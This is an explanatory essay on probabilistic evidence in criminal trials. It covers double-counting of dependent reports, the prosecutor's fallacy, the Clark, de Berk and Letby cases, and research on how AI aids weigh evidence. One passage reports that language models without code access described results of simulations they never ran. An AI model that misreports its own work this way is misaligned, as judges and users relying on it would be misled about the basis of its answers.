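A case file may record one person's accusation several times, in a police notebook, a signed statement, a hearing transcript, a doctor's notes and the prosecutor's outline. If an AI aid treated these as five independent accusations, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, it would put the probability of guilt at 99.8% instead of the correct 8%.

None of the experiments on this problem described here used legal evidence. They used web pages, news reports, medical papers and invented scenarios.

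Many AI aids first retrieve documents and then answer from them. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested how models weigh such documents, drawing on a collection of 15,058 web documents about 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions. On 200 of the questions, Naphade gave models up to ten documents opposing their initial answer. Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer in 63% of cases when the documents were different and in 70% when they were rewordings of a single document. The other three models showed the same pattern. Repetition had less effect when the model had already seen one document on each side, which is closer to a trial, but only the largest model showed this consistently.

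*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) used 80 false claims about invented people so that the models had almost nothing but the reports to rely on. The table shows the share of these claims that each model accepted as true.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies and a note that they are one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
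| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models did not adjust for the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro adjusted too much: three copies of a report are worth the same as one, so it should have accepted about 64% of the claims, as it did when given one report, but it accepted fewer.

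These are older models, and the best recent ones can get the weights almost exactly right when told how the evidence is related. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models puzzles with calculable answers in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. Two sources each issue three reports about a yes-or-no fact, every report is right 65% of the time, and the prompt states how strongly reports from one source depend on each other. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are independent, 1.7 or 1.3 at two intermediate levels of dependence, and 1 if they are copies. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched these values closely. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave three copies the weight of 2.9 independent reports.

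Telling a model to count each source once can make its answers worse when the reports are independent. When Shao and colleagues gave this instruction, Opus and Sol followed it perfectly, and so ignored good evidence in the puzzles with independent reports. The instruction also hurt Haiku on those puzzles, though it helped when the reports were copies. In a court case, an order to ignore repeats would be right for five copies of one statement but wrong for two neighbours who saw the same fight from different windows.

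Case files don't state how far pieces of evidence depend on each other, so a model would have to notice the connection and then take it into account. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 could notice a connection without taking it into account. Each medical claim tested had two papers from one clinical trial and a third from a separate trial. Asked which paper came from an independent trial, GPT-5.5 was right in all 30 attempts across three claims. Asked in separate conversations to weigh the evidence, it marked the second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all 15 attempts. It had no trouble with exact repeats. In court, the nearest equivalent to the second paper is a second, fuller statement from the same witness, which may add detail but isn't independent corroboration.

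On two further claims, Krishna and colleagues labelled each paper with its trial and told the model to combine the evidence trial by trial. GPT-5.5 went from making the error in four attempts out of five to never making it, and it still gave the independent trial full credit. Two smaller models made the error every time, with or without the labels. The behaviour was stable across repeated attempts, but these covered only a handful of medical questions.

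Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested the effects of repetition and new evidence separately across 300 closely matched invented scenarios. They first repeated a report, then had another speaker pass on the same record, and then gave that speaker a separate record. The figures are changes, in percentage points, in how often the model chose the answer the reports supported.

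| Model | Repeating the report | Another speaker, same record | A separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |

GPT-5.4 behaved much as a careful fact-finder would. Claude Opus 4.7 gave repetition and an extra speaker together as much weight as new evidence. GPT-6 Sol moved away from an answer when a report supporting it was repeated. Its sensitivity to separate records also depended on the set-up, and was only 0.7 points in another part of the same study. Good performance on one arrangement of the evidence is therefore a poor guide to performance on another.

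### How a summary hides the overlap

Suppose an AI aid reports that two witnesses identified the defendant. This is true whether the second report is independent, giving a likelihood ratio of 81, or a copy of the first, giving a ratio of 9. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no fixed rule can be right in both cases if it uses only what the reports say and how reliable each one is. The rule would also need to know where each report came from, which summaries often omit to save space.

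Checking for similar wording is a poor way to detect that pieces of evidence depend on each other. The software that Metales and colleagues used to find copied news articles linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded. If one AI aid summarizes the witness statements and another weighs the summaries, the rewording removes the shared phrases that might have alerted a lawyer to a common source.

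Even the way a file is divided into documents can change how much its contents influence a model's answer. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small models the same 160 words either as one record or split into four. Splitting the text raised its influence on the answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. Asking a model which document influenced its answer most may not reveal this effect. When Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B that question, it picked the right document for only 26% of questions.

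With a network, the modeller at least has to decide whether to draw an arrow between the two accusations, and a cross-examiner can challenge that choice. But a modeller who doesn't know that the witnesses talked will leave the arrow out and get 45%, the same figure as an AI aid that treats the accusations as independent.

The answers of several AI aids also depend on each other, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured this for ten language models that grade the answers of other models, and found that a unanimous verdict provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent verdicts.

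## The chance of the evidence and the chance of guilt

The jury in *People v. Collins* heard how rarely a couple fits the description, but it needed the probability that this couple was innocent. The transposed conditional, or prosecutor's fallacy, is the mistake of treating the probability of the evidence given innocence as the probability of innocence given the evidence.

### One match and three answers

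The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a case in which blood at a crime scene matches the defendant, and 5% of people who did not leave it would also match. Suppose the other evidence leaves 100 people, including the defendant, who are equally likely to have left the blood. The prior probability that he left it is then 1%. The person who left the blood will match, and so will about five of the others. The defendant is one of about six people who match, so the probability that the blood is his is about 17%.

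A prosecutor who transposes the conditional says there is a 5% chance that the blood is someone else's, and so a 95% chance that it is the defendant's. The defence fallacy errs the other way. The defence lawyer says that about 500 people in a town of 10,000 would match, so the chance that the defendant left the blood is 1 in 500 and the match is worthless. This ignores whatever evidence narrowed the 10,000 people to 100. Even on the lawyer's own figures, the match raises the probability twentyfold, from 0.01% to 0.2%.

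The match has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.05 = 20 in all these calculations. Someone who mistakes 20 for the posterior odds gets a probability of 20/21, or about 95%, which is the prosecutor's answer. So the fallacy has the same effect as tacitly assuming even odds before the match. Reporting likelihood ratios instead of match rates doesn't prevent this. An expert who says that a finding is 20 times more probable if the blood is the defendant's can easily leave jurors thinking that he is 20 times more likely to have left it than not. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) describes a recent case in which the prosecution committed the fallacy, and argues that experts who report likelihood ratios still lack guidance on avoiding it.

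### What English courts told DNA experts

In DNA cases, people confuse the random match probability, which is the chance that an unrelated person would match a trace, with the chance that the defendant is innocent. At Andrew Deen's trial, this probability was 1 in 3 million. Times Higher Education's *Probable cause?* recounts that the court heard the figure described both as the chance of the DNA evidence if Deen was innocent and as the chance that he was innocent. The Court of Appeal ruled in 1993 that the confusion was unfair to him, and more convictions were overturned on appeal after lawyers looked for the same mistake in other cases.

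In *Regina v Doheny, Adams* (1996), the court laid down a procedure under which an expert may give the random match probability but not the probability that the defendant left the trace. (The Adams in this case is not the defendant in *R v Adams*, whose lawyers tried to teach the jury Bayes's rule.) LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure*, a digest from an association of London criminal solicitors, describes how the rule applied in *Pringle v The Queen*, a Jamaican appeal of 2003. The expert had testified that the sperm came from Pringle. She was entitled to say how likely the same DNA bands were to turn up, but the jury had to decide the source of the sperm on all the evidence.

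The court also suggested that the judge tell jurors that there were probably only "four or five males" in the area who could have left the stain, that the defendant was one of them, and that they must decide on all the evidence whether he left it. This replaces a tiny probability with a small group of people, which is much harder to transpose. Psychologists have found that people neglect prior probabilities less when they see counts instead of probabilities.

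Counts can lead jurors into the defence fallacy, however, if they treat the four or five men as equally likely suspects. The court guarded against this with an example in which 26 men in the United Kingdom share a profile, roughly one in a million. With no other evidence, the probability that the defendant is the right man is about 4%. If other evidence had already made him one of 1,000 equally probable men, the match would raise the probability to about 99.9%. This is why the court remarked that a slight further connection to the crime is likely to be enough.

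Experts need not always give a number. In *R v Dlugosz, R v Pickering & R v MDS* (2013), the Court of Appeal rejected the defendants' argument that an expert should not offer an opinion on DNA findings without a match probability. Jurors who hear an opinion in words have no figure to transpose, but they also have no figure to put into Bayes's rule.

### The trial of Sally Clark

Sally Clark, an English solicitor, lost her first son, Christopher, in December 1996, when he was 11 weeks old. Her second son, Harry, died in January 1998 at 8 weeks. She had been alone with each baby when he fell ill. The pathologist Alan Williams first attributed Christopher's death to a lung infection, but changed his mind after deciding that someone had shaken Harry. The medical experts at her 1999 trial disagreed widely, and witnesses on both sides said they would have recorded the cause of each death as "unascertained".

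Sir Roy Meadow, a professor of paediatrics, took the statistic from a large study of cot deaths, sudden infant deaths that remain unexplained after a full investigation. For households with a wage earner, no smoker and no young mother with an earlier child, the study put the rate at 1 in 8,543 births. Meadow multiplied 8,543 by itself and told the jury that the chance of two such deaths in one family was 1 in 73 million, and that Britain should see this happen about once a century. He compared it to backing an 80-to-1 winner in the Grand National horse race four years running.

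Squaring is valid only if one cot death in a family leaves the risk of another unchanged. The study's text warned that its figures left out other factors that run in families, but the jury saw only the table. The mathematician Ray Hill later estimated that a second sibling's risk is 5 to 10 times greater, according to a paper for Australia's Folbigg Inquiry into another mother's convictions. That alone would change 1 in 73 million to somewhere between 1 in 7 million and 1 in 15 million. The 1 in 8,543 figure was also uncertain. In *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, written for Clark's appeal, Dawid guessed that it might rest on as few as four deaths. He could not exclude a rate three times as high, which gives about 1 in 9 million when squared.

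Even a correct figure would have been the wrong one to rely on, because the jury already knew that two babies had died and had to decide why. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) made this point in a public statement, noting that some newspapers had reported 1 in 73 million as the chance that the deaths were accidental. Two cot deaths in one family are very rare, but so are two murders, and the jury needed to compare their probabilities. Nobody gave the jury a figure for double murder. The Society also urged courts to let only qualified statisticians present statistical evidence, and its president repeated the request in a letter the next January (Green, 2002).

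The trial judge warned jurors that "we do not convict people in these courts on statistics". The jury convicted Clark by ten votes to two. On her first appeal, in 2000, the court agreed that the figure did not help in deciding whether the deaths were natural, but it upheld the convictions because it thought the rest of the evidence was overwhelming.

That evidence was incomplete. Williams had sent samples from Harry's body for testing, and the laboratory had found the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* in several places, including the fluid around the brain and spine, which is normally sterile. He did not tell the other doctors or the lawyers. When the jurors asked whether there were blood tests for Harry, Williams went back into the witness box and still did not mention the results.

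After the results emerged, a pathologist for the defence concluded that infection was the most likely cause of Harry's death. The prosecution's expert disagreed, but the prosecution accepted that the defence pathologist's view was a respectable medical opinion. In *Clark, R v* (2003), the Court of Appeal quashed both convictions because a jury that had heard this evidence might have decided differently. Clark had spent more than three years in prison. The judges added that the statistics would probably have given them a separate reason to allow the appeal if the lawyers had argued the point fully.

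The judges made the same kind of slip in their own judgment when they wrote that if one of the deaths was not a cot death, the chance that the other was one was 1 in 8,543. That figure is the chance that a newborn baby will die a cot death. Once a baby has died suddenly and unexpectedly, cot death is a common explanation. In the study that Meadow used, 363 of 456 such deaths (80%) were classified as cot deaths.

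### Weighing two rare explanations

Dawid applied the trial's reasoning to murder to show what was wrong with it. In 1996, 14 of the 649,489 babies born in England and Wales were murdered in their first year. Squaring that rate gives 1 in 2.15 billion for two murders, so by Meadow's method one could "exclude" murder with even more confidence than cot death.

He then did the comparison properly, using figures he said were invented. He assumed that the only possible explanations were two cot deaths, with a probability of 1 in 5 million, or two murders, with a probability of 1 in 15 million. He also assumed that the medical signs in the case would appear in 1 in 100 double cot deaths and 1 in 20 double murders.

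| | Two cot deaths | Two murders |
|---|---|---|
| Families affected, out of 150 million like the Clarks | 30 | 10 |
| Chance of the medical signs | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |
| Families affected that also show the signs | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Before the medical evidence, the probability of murder is 10 in 40, or 25%. The medical evidence raises it to 0.5 out of 0.8, or 62.5%, which is still far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The case against Clark rests entirely on the medical evidence, because two cot deaths, though rare, are more likely than two murders.

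The philosopher Neven Sesardic argued in *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?* (2007) that the statisticians had made murder look too rare. He pointed out that Dawid's published calculation counted seven infant murders in England and Wales in 1997, when the police recorded 33, and compared the cot-death rate for low-risk families like Clark's with the murder rate for all families. Some deaths recorded as cot deaths must also be undetected killings, since doctors use the label when they find no cause. Published estimates put the share at around 10% to 20%. Even a small share matters because cot deaths greatly outnumber recorded murders. With Sesardic's inputs, cot death is about 16 times as common as infant murder if every recorded cot death is genuine, and less than 6 times as common if 10% are killings.

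Some direct evidence about double deaths comes from a study of families who had another baby after a cot death. It found 18 families with two cot deaths and two with probable double murders, according to Newswise's *Repeated unexpected infant deaths most likely to be from natural causes*. Combining that 9-to-1 ratio with Dawid's invented medical figures would give a 36% probability that Clark murdered her sons. Sesardic's worry applies here too, because the researchers also had to judge which deaths were natural.

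### When the comparison leaves an explanation out

Both sides of that argument compared cot death with murder, but the convictions were overturned because of an infection. Suppose we add a third explanation to Dawid's table, that both boys died of an undetected disease, and assume purely for illustration that this was as probable beforehand as two murders and as likely to produce the medical signs. The table now has 0.5 families for murder, 0.3 for cot death and 0.5 for disease, so the probability of murder falls from 62.5% to 38%, although we have not corrected any of Dawid's numbers. The likelihood ratio of the medical signs for murder also falls, from 5 against cot death alone to 2.5 against all the natural explanations together.

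A likelihood ratio therefore weighs evidence only between the explanations someone put into it. If an important one is missing, the ratio can be accurate for the pair and badly misleading about guilt. A false alternative is similarly misleading. In the assault case, the alternative in the laboratory's ratio of 1,000 was a denial the defendant had never made, since he said he had visited with a cut hand.

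A Bayesian network doesn't prevent this by itself. Whoever builds it has to think of the infection, and a network for Clark's case would have lacked it in 1999 because Williams had not disclosed the test results.

### Language models on Bayes problems

According to *CogBias* (2026), researchers found in 2024 that GPT-4 neglected prior probabilities about as often as people do. Models now do much better when a problem supplies the numbers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested them on invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six experiments, so the problems could not have appeared in the models' training data. Each model received the prior probability of every class, the chances of each experimental result and the actual results, and had to state the posterior probabilities.

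Five open models did badly when they answered immediately. The newer ones often picked the right protein but gave it far too much or too little probability. Three of the models could also reason at length before answering, and when they did, they came close to the exact answers. Their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

Filbry and colleagues also made a version that is too complicated for an exact formula and calls for a simulation. Without a way to run code, models set up the problem correctly but reported the results of simulations they had never run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the correct answers. A judge would have little reason to doubt the invented results, so it is worth checking whether an AI aid ran the calculation it describes.

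The same study found that when models were asked about related events in separate chats, their answers usually broke the basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios. When the questions were asked in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers broke these rules in 10% of scenarios. If a prosecutor and a defence lawyer each ask the same system half of a question, the two answers may contradict each other.

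A model that gets the answer right may still fault a person who gives the same answer. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old, on a story about a man and a woman, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, then updated after learning that one of them had performed surgery. Their answers came close to Bayes's rule. But when a hypothetical person reasoned the same way, the models judged that person harshly, more so than human participants did. An AI aid that behaved like this could criticise a witness or a draft judgment for using prior probabilities correctly.

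In almost every trial, the two models also put the chance that a nurse performs surgery at exactly 0%. A zero in the denominator makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so no later evidence could change the conclusion. A fact-finder should be wary of any AI aid that assigns zero probability to an innocent explanation.

There seems to be no published test of whether current models transpose a random match probability when they summarise an expert's report. The closest courtroom study, *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), had models play jurors and measured how defendants' emotional statements swayed them. The models' early impressions tended to persist, but the study did not test match statistics. Good results on the protein problems may not carry over, because a summary can transpose a conditional by moving an "if", without any arithmetic. Models are less reliable when probabilities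 are expressed in words. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), 29 models scored between 20% and 82% on inferences from worded probabilities.

The errors that remain may also be hard for people to catch, because a judge is less likely to notice a mistake that he would have made himself. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested 38 models on logic problems and found that typical human fallacies made up a larger share of the wrong answers in stronger models. The correlation was moderate, and these were not Bayes problems.

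### Proposing the explanation nobody mentioned

All the Bayes problems above either listed the possible explanations or let the model choose its own and checked only whether it updated their probabilities consistently. Clark's lawyers needed someone to think of an infection and ask for the test results. There is less evidence on whether models can do this, and it is less encouraging. In the problems that Dettki and colleagues set, models treated the causes named in the question as nearly the only ones.

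*AbductionBench* (2026) brings together tests of abductive reasoning, which means finding plausible explanations for observations. When evidence arrived gradually, models rarely revised their first explanation. Within a given set of problems, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy, perhaps because harder problems took longer. When models could choose what to ask, those that began with a relevant question were more likely to reach the right answer, but their later questions became less relevant.

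Such tests can also fail to measure how well a model finds alternative explanations. *GEAR* (2025) points out that many of them accept only one "correct" explanation, so a model gets no credit for a different one that fits the evidence equally well. The study generated 17,835 explanations that fitted a few initial observations, then checked them against up to four more. Some still fitted, but gave conflicting predictions about other cases. In a trial, the defence is looking for an explanation that fits all the evidence and points away from guilt. A more relevant test would give a model the Clark file as it stood in 1999 and check whether it asked for Harry's blood tests, as the jurors did.

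## Which evidence reaches the calculation

Sally Clark's jury never saw Harry's test results, and Bayes's rule uses only the evidence someone supplies. A network with the right arrows and probabilities can therefore still give the wrong answer if people gathered the evidence in a way that favoured one side.

In principle, the calculation should use the probability that the evidence would reach the court, which depends on how people looked for it. If investigators would have presented the same list of suspicious deaths whether or not a nurse was guilty, the list has a likelihood ratio of 1, however alarming it looks.

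### Lucia de Berk

In 2001 a child died suddenly at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague. The nurse in charge was Lucia de Berk, whose colleagues had gossiped for months about her difficult childhood and striking personality. The hospital announced that the death was completely unexpected and reviewed earlier deaths and resuscitations during her shifts. Investigators also looked at the Red Cross Hospital, where she had worked before. The prosecutor asked Henk Elffers, a law psychologist, whether she could have been present at so many incidents by chance. *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, 2010) gives the figures he used.

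| | Juliana Children's Hospital | Red Cross, ward 41 | Red Cross, ward 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts in the period | 1,029 | 366 | 339 |
| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 |
| All incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Incidents in her shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 |

Elffers assumed that incidents fall on shifts at random. On that assumption, the chance that all eight incidents at the children's hospital fell in de Berk's 142 shifts is about 1 in 9 million. He multiplied this by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, because the same coincidence could have made any of them a suspect. That gives about 1 in 335,000. The chances for the two Red Cross wards are about 1 in 73 and 1 in 14. He multiplied the three probabilities and reported a chance of less than 1 in 342 million.

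Elffers told the judges that this did not make her a murderer, since she might be a poor nurse, have worked harder shifts, or have been framed. But *Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases* (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2021) reports that newspapers repeated the number and that it persuaded even sceptical journalists. In March 2003 the court sentenced her to life imprisonment for four murders and three attempted murders.

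Multiplying the three results was an elementary mistake. A nurse with an average record on a ward has about an even chance of seeing at least as many incidents as she did. Elffers's method would therefore give a nurse with an average record on each of 20 wards a figure of about one in a million. In *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*, Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008), two of whom had been expert witnesses for the defence, also objected that the children's hospital data could not fairly test the suspicion they had raised. They repeated the calculation with the Red Cross wards alone, after correcting de Berk's shifts on ward 41 from one to three. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong kept Elffers's data but dropped his assumption that all nurses are equally likely to meet an incident, since some call a doctor sooner than others.

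| Calculation | Chance of a record like hers |
|---|---|
| Elffers's report | 1 in 342 million |
| His assumptions, with all three wards pooled | 1 in 3.8 million |
| Red Cross wards only, pooled | about 1 in 260 |
| Red Cross wards only, allowing for different incident rates | about 1 in 45 |
| All three wards, with nurses who differ | 1 in 49 |

The last figure depends on a generous assumption about how much incident rates vary between nurses. Under Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong's formula, in two out of three pairs of nurses, one has at least twice the other's rate. They call this variation modest, but had no data on the other nurses to check it. They also calculated the normal rate from all 27 incidents, including the 14 in de Berk's own shifts. If the normal rate is calculated from only the other nurses' shifts, the same formula gives about 1 in 640.

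### How the incidents got onto the list

All these calculations used the hospitals' list of incidents largely unchanged. Nobody had written down a definition of an incident, and much of the list came from the memories of witnesses who knew whom the police suspected. Gill, Fenton and Lagnado report that people left out events they could explain and moved others from one shift to the next. Several medical experts classed an event as suspicious explicitly because de Berk had been present. One incident first counted against her was reclassified as no incident after it turned out to have happened during her holiday.

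Elffers had also assumed that the number of incidents on the children's ward was abnormal. There had been none the year before, but even more the year before that, when the ward had another name. The hospital's director had not told the investigators this.

Small omissions have a large effect on a calculation like this. In the hospital's list, the 887 shifts that de Berk did not work contain no incidents. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong calculated that one forgotten incident in those shifts would change the result from 1 in 9 million to 1 in 1.1 million. Four would make it 1 in 30,000, and eight 1 in 1,900.

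Selection alone could produce the whole pattern. Suppose that 58 children had deteriorated on the ward, spread evenly over the shifts. De Berk worked 14% of the shifts, so she would have been present for about eight of them. If the hospital then called only those eight suspicious, it would have sent the court exactly the figures in the first table, without a killer or any unusual coincidence. Less extreme selection in The Hague would still have made the calculation worthless.

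### "Give us a better number"

In 2004 the appeal court convicted de Berk of seven murders and three attempted murders. The judges wrote that no statistical calculation had played any part in their verdict. But they required convincing medical proof of only one or two murders. They treated the rest as proved because it was so improbable that she would be present at all those incidents by chance, which is the same inference the calculation had been used to support.

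The critics had trouble offering the judges an alternative. Meester (2019), in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, recalls the court's answer when he contested Elffers's figure, "give us a better number". The request is understandable, because judges have to decide with what they have, and an expert who only rejects a figure doesn't tell them how much weight the defendant's presence deserves. But no statistical method could have recovered the incidents missing from the list, so the best available answer was that the data could not support any precise number.

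The econometrician Aart de Vos did offer one. He multiplied a prior probability of guilt of 1 in 100,000 by a likelihood ratio for each of four pieces of evidence: 1/2 because she never confessed, 50 for toxic substances in two patients' blood, 7,000 for the incidents in her shifts, and 5 for a diary entry about giving in to a "compulsion". This gives odds of 8.75 to 1, a probability of about 90%, which he thought too low to convict. Meester and colleagues replied that hardly any of these numbers could be justified. The calculation also depends heavily on evidence that later failed. Changing the toxicology ratio from 50 to 1 lowers the probability to 15%, even if the 7,000 for the flawed list is kept.

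Metta de Noo, a doctor who happened to be the sister-in-law of the hospital's chief paediatrician, came to doubt the medical evidence. She and her brother, the philosopher Ton Derksen, re-examined the records, and their campaign for a review led to the case being reopened. De Berk left prison in 2008, and the toxicological case against her collapsed. In 2010 a court acquitted her of all charges. The judges praised the nurses, including de Berk, for trying to save the patients, and said that medical errors had shortened those patients' lives.

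### Putting the search into the network

Gill, Fenton and Lagnado built a small network for an invented case of this kind. Its four statements are that the nurse is a serial killer, that something unknown has changed in the hospital, that a cluster of bad events has appeared around the nurse, and that there is hard evidence she murdered a particular patient. They set the prior probability that the nurse is a serial killer at 1 in a million and that of a relevant hospital change at 1 in 100. A killer almost certainly produces a cluster. A hospital change produces one around a given nurse with probability 1 in 100, and chance alone does so with probability 1 in 100,000.

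Given the cluster alone, the probability that she is a killer is 0.9%, and the probability of a hospital change is over 90%. Hard evidence of one murder, assumed to be 990 times as probable if she is a killer as if she is not, raises the 0.9% to about 90%. If investigators look for such evidence and find none, the probability that she is a killer falls to almost zero.

The network allows for unnoticed changes, which the Dutch court did not consider, but it has no statement about how investigators chose the events. Suppose we add one, "investigators picked the events after they suspected her", and suppose that such a search produces an apparent cluster for 1 in 100 innocent suspects, whether or not anything has changed in the hospital. The probability that she is a killer, given both the cluster and the hard evidence, then drops from 90% to 9%. The original arithmetic was correct, but it applied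 to a cluster that nobody had searched for.

It would be better to prevent the problem during the investigation. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, recommends that the doctors who judge whether a death is suspicious should not know whether the suspect had access to the patient. A lead investigator can know everything and pass on only what each specialist needs. The report cites an experiment in which forensic pathologists read the same autopsy findings about a dead child. They were more likely to call the death a homicide if the child was black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than if the child was white and with a grandmother. Some pathologists responded that the carer is relevant. Even if they are right, a court that also hears about the carer separately would count that fact twice, because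 it has already influenced the pathologist's opinion.

### The Lucy Letby shift chart

Suspicion that starts with a run of deaths can be correct. The English doctor Harold Shipman's patients died at an unusual rate, and investigators then found altered medical records, altered wills and lethal doses of sedatives. The dispute over Lucy Letby, a neonatal nurse at the Countess of Chester Hospital in England, is partly about whether the other evidence against her is as independent of the initial suspicion as the evidence against Shipman was.

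Letby's trial opened in October 2022. The prosecution showed the jury a chart of about two dozen deaths and collapses between June 2015 and June 2016, with a mark for each nurse on duty. Letby had a mark at every event, and no other nurse had nearly as many. In August 2023 the jury convicted her of murdering seven babies and trying to murder six others. In July 2024 a second jury convicted her of one more attempted murder.

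Statisticians, including Richard Gill, objected that the chart listed the events the prosecution had chosen and left out other deaths on the unit in the same period. A chart of the events a defendant is charged with will nearly always show her present at all of them, because prosecutors do not charge people with events they could not have caused. The chart helps identify who did it only if the jury already accepts that someone deliberately harmed these babies and that one person was responsible for all of it. The objection is weaker if doctors picked out the events without knowing the rota, as Dewi Evans, the prosecution's main medical expert, has said he did.

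Prosecutors answer that they never put a probability to the jury and that the case rested on other evidence. They relied on medical testimony about each collapse, blood tests suggesting that someone had given insulin to two babies, and Letby's handwritten notes, which the defence read as anguish, not confession. The Court of Appeal refused her permission to appeal in 2024. Her grounds concerned the medical evidence, the judge's directions and a complaint about a juror, so the court did not have to rule on the chart. In February 2025 an international panel of doctors, led by the neonatologist Shoo Lee, said it had found no medical evidence of murder. Her lawyers then applied to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send a conviction back to the Court of Appeal. The Crown Prosecution Service points out that two juries and the appeal judges have already considered the case.

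The objections to the chart do not show that she is innocent. If the medical evidence is sound without the chart, the convictions do not depend on the chart. But if experts judged an ambiguous collapse partly by who was on duty, the medical evidence has the same fault as the chart.

### Where an examiner draws the line

An examiner who compares two fingerprints also selects evidence when she decides how similar they must be before she reports a match. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, calculated the effect of moving that threshold, using a statistical model fitted to a large test of fingerprint examiners. In the model, prints from the same finger usually look more alike than prints from different fingers, but the two ranges of similarity overlap.

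The likelihood ratio of a reported match is the rate of true matches divided by the rate of false ones. At the threshold the tested examiners used, it was about 500. Lowering the threshold slightly cut the ratio to about 250. At a still lower threshold, examiners would report a match for 88% of same-finger pairs and 2.2% of different-finger pairs, and the ratio would be about 39. With prior odds of 1 to 100, a ratio of 500 makes it 83% probable that the prints come from the same finger, and a ratio of 39 makes it 28% probable, although the jury hears the word "match" in both cases.

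Thompson then used a Bayesian network to simulate a simple legal system. An eyewitness picks out 80% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent ones. The court convicts if the witness and the examiner both identify the suspect. If the witness identifies the suspect but the examiner is unsure, it convicts half the time. Otherwise it acquits. The table gives the results at four thresholds.

| Threshold for a match | Guilty suspects convicted | Innocent suspects convicted |
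|---|---|---|
| Highest | 53.2% | 0.6% |
| Close to the tested examiners' | 62.4% | 1.6% |
| Lower | 69.6% | 3.5% |
| Lower still | 74.4% | 6.3% |

An examiner might lower the threshold because she has heard that the suspect confessed. Thompson calls such information task-irrelevant, since a confession does not change how similar the prints should look if they come from the same finger, or if they come from different fingers. A curved surface under the print does change that, so she should know about it. The confession may well help her name the right person more often, but the jury will also hear the confession and will treat the match as independent support.

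Whether a lower threshold is worthwhile depends on what share of the suspects are guilty. Thompson counted each correct verdict as +1, each wrongful acquittal as −1 and each wrongful conviction as −10. If 10% of suspects are guilty, the highest threshold gives the best total, and if 90% are guilty, the lowest does. He still thinks examiners should not adjust the threshold case by case, because they usually hear about the other evidence from the police. His system is far too simple to estimate real rates of wrongful conviction, but the likelihood ratio falls because the two ranges overlap, not because of the particular numbers he used.

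### What an AI aid leaves out

An AI aid that summarises a case file also selects what reaches the fact-finder, and its input usually includes the police's theory along with the evidence. If it then marks some events as suspicious, it may repeat the circular reasoning in de Berk's case. A court could borrow the blinding procedure and have the system describe each item before it receives the rest of the file.

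Researchers at Seoul National University tested whether models detect omissions in Korean court work. Their *TriBench-Ko* (2026) has 1,414 yes-or-no items on summarising rulings, finding precedents, extracting legal issues and linking evidence to the claims it is meant to prove. For the omission items, the researchers removed something legally essential from a correct answer, and the model had to reject the result. Three Korean attorneys reviewed the items.

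Omission was the hardest of the eight risks tested. GPT-5.4, the best of the 13 models overall, was right on 93% of the items about invented content but only about 58% of those about omissions, where guessing would score about 50%. In one item, the Korean Supreme Court had held a mortgage contract void because a party lacked the capacity to make decisions. Qwen3.5-9B accepted a summary that gave this outcome but left out the evidence for it and the court's reasons for rejecting the lower court's view. A judge who read only that summary would have no sign that anything was missing.

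These results are limited because the models had to answer yes or no immediately, without reasoning at length, and stronger models have appeared since. The models generally did better on the evidence items than on finding precedents, but the omission items about evidence came from only five source texts. The models also judged statements that people had written, so the scores do not measure how often a model leaves out essential facts when it writes its own summary. Measuring that would require first listing the essential facts in a set of case files, then checking the summaries against the list.

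### Closing the case too early

An AI aid can also overstate what the evidence shows, even when it has all of it. In *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026), models investigated aircraft accidents, vehicle defects and other incidents, but not crimes. Each model started with a few items of evidence and an index of the rest, could request more, and then either named a cause or left the case open and listed what was missing. For the accidents and defects, the official report determined whether naming a cause or leaving the case open was correct, and many such reports leave the cause undetermined.

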